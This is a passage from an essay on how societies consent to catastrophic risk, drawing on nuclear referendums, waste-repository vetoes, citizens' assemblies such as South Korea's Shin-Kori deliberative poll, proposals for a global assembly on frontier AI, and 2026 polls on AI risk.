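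The result still held. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and although later governments explored reviving the plant, its owners gave up in 1985. Zwentendorf power plant's *After the referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. No other vote described here stopped a technology so completely after its builders had spent the money. But Austrians could refuse only their own reactor. Czech plants at Dukovany and Temelín later started up within about 60 kilometres of the border, and the Czechs kept Temelín running after more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition against it in 2002.

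Sweden voted in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The country had six working reactors and more on the way, and voters could choose between three options:

| | Proposal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Finish the planned reactors, up to 12, then phase out nuclear power as electricity needs allow | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with public ownership of important plants and more energy saving | 39.1% |
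| Line 3 | Start no more reactors and close the existing six within ten years | 38.7% |

The rest of the ballots were blank, and turnout was 75.7%, according to the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen. Within two weeks, a CIA memo, *Sweden* (1980), described the result as 58% to 39% in favour of expansion, which is correct if one adds the first two lines together. But both lines also promised an eventual phase-out, in shared wording that Vattenfall's *The Chernobyl plant* quotes, so one could equally say that nearly 97% had voted to end nuclear power. Whoever wrote the options had already settled part of the question, because nobody could vote to keep nuclear power indefinitely.

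Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was only advisory, but party leaders promised to respect it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power*. Parliament capped the number of reactors at 12 and set 2010 as the end date. Sweden built the reactors but did not keep to the end date. In 2010 Parliament instead allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*. The youngest people who voted in 1980 were by then in their late forties, and it is hard to argue that they could bind everyone who came after them, even though Parliament's decision looks like disobedience.

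### Taiwan's repeated votes

In November 2018 Taiwanese voters repealed the legal deadline for closing all reactors by 2025. Two months later the economy minister cited "strong public objection" and said the government would not extend the life of any plant or restart one. The last reactor closed in May 2025.

That August, voters decided whether the Maanshan plant should keep operating "once the competent authority has confirmed that there are no safety concerns". Lee (2025), in *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated*, reports 4.34 million votes in favour and 1.51 million against. Taiwanese law also requires the votes in favour to reach a quarter of the electorate, or 5,000,523, and the proposal fell about 660,000 short. Lee suggests that even the people most affected leaned towards nuclear power, since Orchid Island, which stores low-level nuclear waste, voted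 344 to 181 in favour. Turnout on the island was only 12.1%, however, so fewer than one in twelve of its voters voted yes.

In March 2026, President Lai Ching-te nevertheless announced plans to restart Maanshan and a second plant (Taipei Times, 2026). The regulator finished reviewing the Maanshan plan in September, and the plant could reopen as early as 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

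On 28 November the opposition parties got a second referendum, this time on the same day as local elections. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives preliminary results of 7.43 million votes for ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy and 4.56 million against. The share in favour was 62%, down from 74% in 2025, but turnout had more than doubled to 62.79%, so the proposal passed easily. The two questions differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the date seems to have mattered more than any change of opinion.

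陳 (2026), in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過*, explains that the authorities must now take the steps needed to carry out the referendum result and may not reverse it for two years. They do not have to restart a reactor. The cabinet says it will do so only if the plant is safe, there is a solution for the waste and society agrees. The 7.43 million votes in favour have apparently not met the last condition. Taiwan's government had let its reactors close after voters rejected the deadline for closing them. It later began planning a restart, although a vote for one had failed.

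Neither ballot probably measured how much danger people would accept, either. The 2025 question was premised on the regulator having found no safety concerns, which leaves no residual risk to accept. The 2026 question mentioned reviving the economy but not accidents. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue in the campaign (ABC News, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026). By contrast, the Cambridge board had studied for four months, and the citizens who considered two half-built South Korean reactors in 2017 had several weeks.

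### Who may refuse nuclear waste

A national majority can outvote the people who will live beside a dangerous site. Some countries therefore let the local community refuse. Governments that want to bury spent nuclear fuel have given communities very different powers:

| | Sweden | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | The municipal council | The municipal council | The state's governor or legislature |
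| Who may overrule a refusal | The government, if the need is pressing and no other suitable site exists | Nobody | Congress, by a simple majority in each house |
| The local decision | Östhammar agreed, 38–7, in 2020 | Eurajoki agreed, 20–7, in 2000 | Nevada refused in 2002 |
| What followed | The government approved the site in 2022 | Parliament approved it in 2001 | Congress overruled Nevada |

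In the 1990s, Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, studied sites near two small northern towns, Storuman and Malå. Both towns voted no in referendums, and SKB respected the results and left. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants, including Östhammar, where many families depended on the industry for work. Eurajoki, in Finland, also had a plant. Consent from such places is real because they could have refused, but it comes from people who were already used to the danger and had jobs to protect.

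In 1987 Congress dropped sites in other states and told officials to study only Yucca Mountain, Nevada, about 150 kilometres from Las Vegas, as a place to store nuclear waste. Nevada had no nuclear power station. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it. The House of Representatives overrode him by 306 votes to 117, and the Senate followed. Dozens of states wanted to send their waste elsewhere, so Congress was always likely to override Nevada's veto.

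It is reasonable to let a legislature overrule one community on nuclear waste, because the waste already exists and has to go somewhere. But Nevada kept fighting the Yucca Mountain repository through the courts and Congress, which stopped funding the project in 2011, and no waste has gone there. In Finland, the municipality of Eurajoki had an absolute veto and agreed to host a repository, which has since been built.

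### Whether payments buy consent

Congress had offered Nevada money too, but the state declined it. Under the 1987 law, Nevada would have received $10 million a year before the first waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards if it had given up its right to object.

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that might have to host a nuclear waste repository, whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes. The researchers then asked the same people to suppose that parliament would also pay each resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year. Support fell to 25%. Few respondents said that the offer made the site seem more dangerous. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, but saw it as a bad deal once payment was offered. The offer was hypothetical,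 though, and Wolfenschiessen did vote for the repository in 1995, but voters in the surrounding canton blocked it.

Sweden arranged its payments more cleverly, so that nobody could call them a price for taking the waste. In 2009, before choosing between the municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn, SKB and its owners agreed to put 1.5 to 2 billion kronor into local development, with three-quarters going to the municipality that was not chosen.

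Payment can be a fair return for carrying a burden on everybody's behalf. That is much easier to argue if the community can refuse and keeps its veto while it bargains, which is what Nozick meant by market compensation. Without a veto, the payment is at best compensation paid in advance for harm. Even with a veto, a council accepts the money on behalf of all residents, including those who voted against the site.

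### The host community for an AI model

The neighbours of a nuclear waste repository are easy to identify, but it's hard to say who the neighbours of an AI model are when developers release it worldwide. Residents of San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, are no more exposed to a pandemic that a model helped to start than residents of Lagos are. A town can refuse a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, but the company can run the same model somewhere else, and the town will be in just as much danger from it.

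Malå's refusal worked because the waste went elsewhere. A country that refuses an AI model is still exposed to it as long as any other country allows it, so a local veto would protect people only if it stopped the release everywhere, which would let any one community block it for the whole world. Compensation would also be too expensive to extend to everyone at risk. The Swedish agreement came to as much as $5,000 for each resident of the two municipalities, and paying that much to everyone alive would take about $40 trillion.

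The host community for such a model is therefore everyone, as the all-affected principle also implies, and no council can vote on everyone's behalf. Parts of the Cambridge system could still work without one. A law could require each AI company's internal safety committee to include an outsider approved by a public body, as Cambridge required of Harvard and MIT. A government could also appoint residents to examine a model before release, with paid experts, access to the test results and several months to study them. But while Sullivan could pick eight people he knew of in a small city and have most residents accept them, a national or international board would need a different way of choosing members that strangers would trust.

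## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A government can avoid hand-picking its citizens, as Cambridge's city manager did, by drawing them by lot. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, is a survey of a random sample before and after it has studied and discussed an issue. There have been over 1,000 such processes worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*

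### From the lottery to the result

The two methods share most of their steps:

1. Organisers contact thousands of people at random and ask who would take part. From the volunteers they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and sometimes opinion.
2. Members receive a written briefing with the main facts and arguments, which people from the opposing camps have checked or partly written.
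3. They discuss it in small groups, where a moderator stops the most talkative from taking over.
4. The groups put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. An assembly drafts recommendations and votes on them. In a deliberative poll, each person privately answers the original questions again, and nobody has to agree on a text.
6. Whoever commissioned the exercise responds as its mandate requires. The mandate is the promise or law that settles beforehand what follows from the result.

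News events can also shift opinions, so careful organisers survey a control group that did not deliberate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, did this in October 2025 when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about consumers (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, told the Denizen podcast that members chosen by lot have different incentives from politicians, because they have no campaign to pay for and can't seek re-election. A lottery also prevents a mayor or a company from picking people who will give the desired answer.

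Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. Organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. Organisers can correct for having too few young people, but volunteers may also be more curious or more trusting than their neighbours, which is much harder to correct for.

Small groups can also differ from the public by chance. The margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 5 percentage points for 471 people and 10 for 100. If an assembly of 100 votes 54 to 46, a second assembly could easily vote the other way.

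An assembly's mandate matters as much as how its members are sampled. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, but the decision belonged to voters, who ended the ban in a referendum the following year.

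### Two half-built reactors in South Korea

South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the cities of Ulsan and Busan. During his 2017 presidential campaign, Moon Jae-in had promised to stop them. By then the reactors were 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The nuclear regulator had approved construction a year earlier, so the dispute was about whether the country wanted reactors that officials already considered safe enough.

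Moon handed the question to an independent commission and promised to respect its recommendation, according to Aju Daily. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the state-owned power company suspended work for three months and expected the suspension to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

The commission first surveyed about 20,000 people by phone. From the roughly 6,000 who were willing to take part, it drew a group of 500 that matched the population in age and sex and matched the survey's results in views on the reactors. Participedia, a public database of such exercises, records that 478 came to an orientation in September. They then received a 70-page sourcebook. The commission wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. After a month of study, 471 people completed a final weekend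 of talks, questions and group discussion from 13 to 15 October.

Support for finishing the reactors grew at each stage:

| | Finish | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone survey, August to September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final weekend | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final weekend | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| When asked to choose one or the other | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

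Much of this change came from undecided people making up their minds. Among those with an opinion in the phone survey, 57% already wanted to finish the reactors (36.6 ÷ 64.2), and the final figure was 2.5 points higher. Support changed more within some groups, rising from about 18% to 57% among participants in their twenties.

The final questionnaire also asked about nuclear power in general: 53.2% wanted the country to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. At least one participant in eight must therefore have wanted to finish these reactors and also reduce nuclear power (59.5 + 53.2 − 100 = 12.7%). A referendum on the reactors alone would not have shown this, and either side could have claimed a much broader victory. A third of participants chose stricter safety standards when asked what the government should do next if it finished the reactors.

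Commission head Kim Ji-hyung announced the recommendation on 20 October (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Moon accepted it two days later, although it contradicted his election promise, and asked his supporters to do the same. He thanked the commission for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*). His government resumed construction and, in line with the second result, cancelled plans for six more reactors. Yoon Suk-yeol, elected president in 2022, reversed the policy of reducing nuclear power. Residents of the surrounding region have monitored the construction since 2018 and can suggest changes, according to Asia Business Daily.

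This case is closer to a public decision about catastrophic risk than any exercise on AI has been. More than three million people live within 30 kilometres of the site, and the danger of an accident was one of the main arguments for stopping construction. But the commission asked people whether to finish or stop construction, not what probability of a meltdown they would tolerate. Moon also kept the legal authority throughout, so the 471 participants decided the matter only because he had promised in advance to follow their decision and kept that promise.

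The people living nearest had little influence. About 2% of South Koreans live in Ulsan, so a random sample of 471 would include only about ten of them. When officials wanted to store more nuclear waste at the Wolseong plant in 2020, they instead drew 145 people from the host city, Gyeongju. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that 81.4% of them agreed, but that anti-nuclear groups called the process hasty and invalid because it left out the neighbouring residents of Ulsan. Organisers can use a lottery to represent a population fairly, but they have to choose that population some other way.

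### Public deliberation about AI

None of the exercises on AI described here asked participants to accept or refuse a catastrophic risk. Technology companies commissioned many of them and mostly asked people what they wanted as users. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford on a deliberative poll about chatbots (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*) with 1,545 participants (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*). Democracy Technologies reports that one online session covered how chatbots should give advice and the other covered how they should interact with people. According to Tech Policy Press, participants in this forum and a later one were open to many uses as long as companies kept users properly informed. The forums gave participants no power over Meta's products.

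Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for another Stanford forum (Stanford CDDRL, *People Shaping AI*). In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how to use AI agents and where they would be most valuable (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). Participants were more willing to trust agents with low-risk tasks than with medical or financial decisions. The risk was to the person using the agent, who can choose not to use it, and the companies did not ask about dangers to people who never use one.

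The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, ran an international survey on how far people would trust AI agents (Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*). An earlier survey, which it ran with OpenAI in 2023, came closer to the subject of catastrophe by asking roughly 1,000 Americans which risks from AI concerned them most. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, concluded that people wanted good governance and an OpenAI more accountable to its users, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. But respondents ranked their concerns without deciding which risks a company may impose.

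In another 2023 project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for Anthropic's models. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and that it gave less biased answers than the standard model in some areas. Anthropic later adopted one principle from the project, about respect for disabled people. But Landemore notes that in January 2026 a small internal team wrote a new set of principles with help from the model and a few outside experts. She also advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways of gathering public input, and she says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

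Governments have consulted smaller groups and also avoided the subject of catastrophe. In early 2024, during Belgium's EU presidency, 60 people drawn by lot met over three weekends and wrote non-binding recommendations for European policy on AI.

Taiwan held a deliberative poll that March on using AI to keep online information reliable. It is one of several polls on AI in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. More than 400 people took part, and Tang has credited them with helping to shape a law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers' identities.

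In 2026, 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, considered how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

These exercises show that people without technical training can discuss AI and reach usable conclusions, even across several countries. But choosing rules for a chatbot is much easier than deciding whether a model's benefits justify a small chance of a million deaths, and people may not deliberate as well about the harder question.

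### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Landemore and Tang argued in 2023 for choosing citizens at random to govern AI (Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). In September 2026 they proposed a global citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance (Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said the industry should slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

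They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter would rather share the stag and leaves only from fear that the others will. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both slow down. A company that races gains 4 whatever its rival does, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from slowing down and 4 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 40%. Nobody needs to force the companies to slow down, because convincing each that the other will probably do so is enough.

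Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. The promised evaluators could provide the verification. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so competitors have little reason to trust their verdict, and foreign governments have even less. The same doubt applies to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding (Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). Neither Beijing nor Washington would trust a body that answered to the other. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

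The assembly's verdict would take effect through assurance rather than coercion. If it called for a slower pace and evaluators confirmed that everyone was keeping to it, each side would have less reason to break away. In August, Landemore had proposed a public process to write a global constitution for AI, which would have a similar kind of force. It would bind governments as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court enforces the Declaration, but governments and campaigners invoke it. She also expected those who refused to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable terms for buying chips.

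The proposal depends heavily on the race being a stag hunt. If the payoff from racing against a rival that has slowed down is 12 rather than 4, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, and trust will not stop it. Some officials seem to think this way. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission: "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." Against such a player, an assembly would need backing from governments able to impose penalties, which would make it somewhat less independent.

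Tang seems to recognise the need for binding rules. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that set deadlines for ending the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies had said they cared about the problem, but investors did not force them to switch until there was a deadline.

An assembly on AI might be able to build on existing projects. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that organisers were setting up, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for citizens' deliberation to become part of international talks on AI governance. Representing the world would be difficult, though. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so an assembly of 100 drawn purely at random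 would have about a 50% chance of including no Kenyans (0.993¹⁰⁰).

### Whether a few hundred people can decide for the rest

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such bodies power over everyone else. Participants resemble the public when they arrive, she argues, but their views match the public's less as they learn more about the issue. Everyone else would then have to accept the result without having gone through the reasoning, which Lafont calls blind deference. Voters can at least choose a politician whose views they share and vote against that politician later, but they have no such control over strangers picked by lot. People outside the assembly also can't know whether they would have joined its majority or its minority.

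Fishkin replies that the change is the purpose of the exercise. Many people have no settled opinion on a technical question, or have one based on a headline. A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had time and good information. He thinks policymakers should give that estimate more weight than an ordinary poll. He would also like everyone to deliberate, and he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday for discussing the issues before an election.

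In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, Landemore answers that a lottery is itself a democratic way to choose representatives, since everyone has the same chance of serving. The public could authorise an assembly in advance, for example by voting to create it, and could still decide the largest questions by referendum. People are not deferring blindly to an assembly if they have authorised it and can read its evidence and reasons. They already accept many decisions by legislators who have studied a bill more closely than they have.

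These replies are good arguments for authority but not for consent. A government can learn from Fishkin's estimate what people would accept, but that is only hypothetical consent. Even in the South Korean poll, about 190 of the 471 participants wanted to stop the reactors. They had a full chance to be heard and lost fairly. That may oblige them to respect the result, but it doesn't mean they agreed to the danger.

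An assembly could still legitimately advise on a risk, which requires only a fair procedure and officials willing to listen. Lafont herself welcomes this use, because a surprising recommendation can start a wider public debate. An assembly could also authorise a risk if a legislature passed a law requiring its approval, just as a criminal jury has power over a defendant who never agreed to its verdict. No legislature could give an assembly that power over people abroad, and an independent global assembly would have no legislature behind it. Its recommendations could be influential, but a company could not treat them as permission.

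Landemore concedes that a hurried global consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is reassuring only if later generations can correct the mistake, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on temporary assemblies and too little on lasting groups of citizens. This matters for catastrophic risk because an assembly that disbands after three weekends can't check whether a company kept its promises. South Korea's monitoring group partly addresses this problem.

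### Briefings, sponsors and delay

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. South Korea's commission let each side write its own chapter of the briefing, and a deliberation on AI could do the same. But much of the evidence about a new model comes from its developer, and experts may disagree as widely as Lipsitch and Fouchier did about bird-flu research. Participants can't resolve such a dispute, but they could say whether they would rather risk approving something disastrous or refusing something useful, and how much evidence a developer should have to provide.

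A sponsor can control an exercise by choosing the question, even if the briefing is unbiased. Meta, for example, asked what principles should guide chatbots, not whether it should release them. The sponsor can also ignore an unwelcome answer. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes warnings that online participation can attract many people without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to act. An assembly on catastrophic risk would therefore need public funding, control over its own agenda and a commitment, made before the result is known, to follow the recommendation or explain publicly why not.

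Assemblies are also slow. The South Korean process took three months, more than three times as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release. Landemore proposes working at three speeds. AI models would first consult a huge number of people and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. If there were time, national assemblies and a final global assembly could amend or replace it.

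The fast stage has serious problems, some of which Landemore acknowledges. The companies with the most to gain would run it on their own platforms. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with the World Values Survey and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries covered. Such models could distort what people told them. The fast stage may be a reasonable way to collect ideas about what AI should be for, but a developer shouldn't use its own product to ask the public whether that product is too dangerous.

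An assembly could also save time by considering a type of risk before any particular model exists. Members might spend three months deciding whether they would ever accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, what benefits would justify it, and how sure experts would have to be. A legislature could put their answer into law, and a regulator could then apply it to each new model in weeks. The assembly could meet again every few years to review how the regulator had used the limit and to revise it.

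## What surveys show about the risks people accept

A pollster can question a thousand people within a week, whereas a citizens' assembly needs months to hear evidence. Researchers have also tried to infer how much risk people accept from the dangers they already live with.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr published an article in *Science* on how much danger Americans accepted in return for what benefits. He assumed that society had found a roughly satisfactory balance by trial and error, so that existing death rates would reveal people's preferences. His method had three steps:

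1. He calculated the number of deaths per person for each hour of exposure to an activity.
2. He put a dollar value on the benefit. For voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, he used what the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he estimated how much the activity added to the average person's income.
3. He plotted risk against benefit, keeping voluntary and involuntary activities apart.

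People seemed to accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones for the same benefit. The accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the danger from an activity that was twice as valuable. Starr suggested that people judged other dangers against the risk of dying from disease, which is about one death per million hours of life. A thousandth of that rate is about 1 in 110,000 a year, close to the British limit for people living near a new nuclear power station.

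Otway and Cohen re-examined Starr's relationships in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) and found them too sensitive to his assumptions and data handling. A more basic problem is that people who live near a power station seldom choose its danger, so Starr's figures for involuntary risks mostly describe risks that institutions imposed rather than risks that people accepted.

Heavy use of AI could also easily be mistaken for acceptance of its risks. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the polling company Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

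### Asking people directly

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits. Both groups then judged how much safer each activity would have to become, or how much more dangerous it could be, for its risk to be just acceptable.

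Participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found a satisfactory balance. They saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. But they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had supposed.

They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people chose them, could control them or understood them. The ratings mostly reflected how unfamiliar a danger was and how much people dreaded it. These two dimensions helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Nuclear power scored very high on both. In related work by the same psychologists, League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

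The experts judged risk mainly by yearly deaths. Some of what the League members dreaded, such as many people dying at once, is reasonable to care about, so it would be wrong to dismiss their answers as ignorance. An AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar, hard to control and possibly fatal to millions, so people would probably demand much more safety from AI than from cars.

The study's seventy-six civic volunteers were a poor sample of the public, and they could demand more safety without paying for it or giving anything up. Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed this kind of research in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

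### American polls in 2026

Recent polls have much better samples. AP-NORC, a polling centre, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

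The finding that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly is fairly robust. In February, 63% said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), although 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in one May poll. But people may give this answer because they fear for their jobs, so these polls are weak evidence of what they think about catastrophic risk.

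In September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. The poll covered 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

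Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked to choose between safety and leading in innovation, 81% put safety first and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

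*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys to check whether such results depended on one pollster's wording. It used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample.

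The wording of the questions affected the results, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good.

### How much depends on the question

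Opinions about extinction vary far more with the wording. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of American voters, and Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) covers a survey by text message. Compared with Quinnipiac's result:

| | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
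| Quinnipiac | 1,202 American adults | Are you concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 3,008 registered American voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% say it is likely |
| Roy Morgan | 3,543 Australian adults | Does AI present a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years? | 25% say it does |

A person can be concerned about extinction while thinking it unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. So a campaigner who cites 73% and a company that cites 27% may both be describing the same public. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of those who called extinction likely hadn't thought about it much, or didn't believe politicians could prevent it.

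Even experts' estimates also depend partly on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers one of three similar questions. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is a specific case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

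Support for a pause depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

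The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked respondents about two opposing statements. Almost half (49.5%) disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it. Either figure alone could mislead, but the two are compatible if many people think that developers are permitted to create AI without being obliged to.

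The list of options matters just as much when pollsters ask who should decide. The Future of Life Institute's respondents preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, and put AI companies fourth. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, the tech industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), while 11% chose the president. Fox's leading options were all politicians or the industry itself. Neither poll gives developers much of a mandate, since most people chose someone else even in the Fox poll.

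Some preferences stay the same when the question is reworded. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 86%. But people can support a standard without agreeing on how strict it should be.

### Differences between countries

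Acceptance of a danger that crosses borders can't rest on American opinion alone, and opinions elsewhere are very different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The gap is probably real but may be smaller than it looks, because online samples in middle-income countries tend to include too many educated city-dwellers.

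If a world vote counted each person equally, enthusiasm in Asia could outweigh worry in North America and Europe. Americans would then face a risk that people in other countries had judged worth taking, as foreigners do now. But the Ipsos question was about ordinary AI products, and someone who likes those might still refuse even a small chance of a pandemic.

### What chance of catastrophe people would tolerate

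Pollsters seldom ask people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. The closest study appears to be an Australian survey of 933 people, reported in the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year worldwide. Experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher.

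*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that would be roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 × 150. AI is not killing nearly that many people now, so the figure makes sense only as an average that includes a small chance of an enormous disaster.

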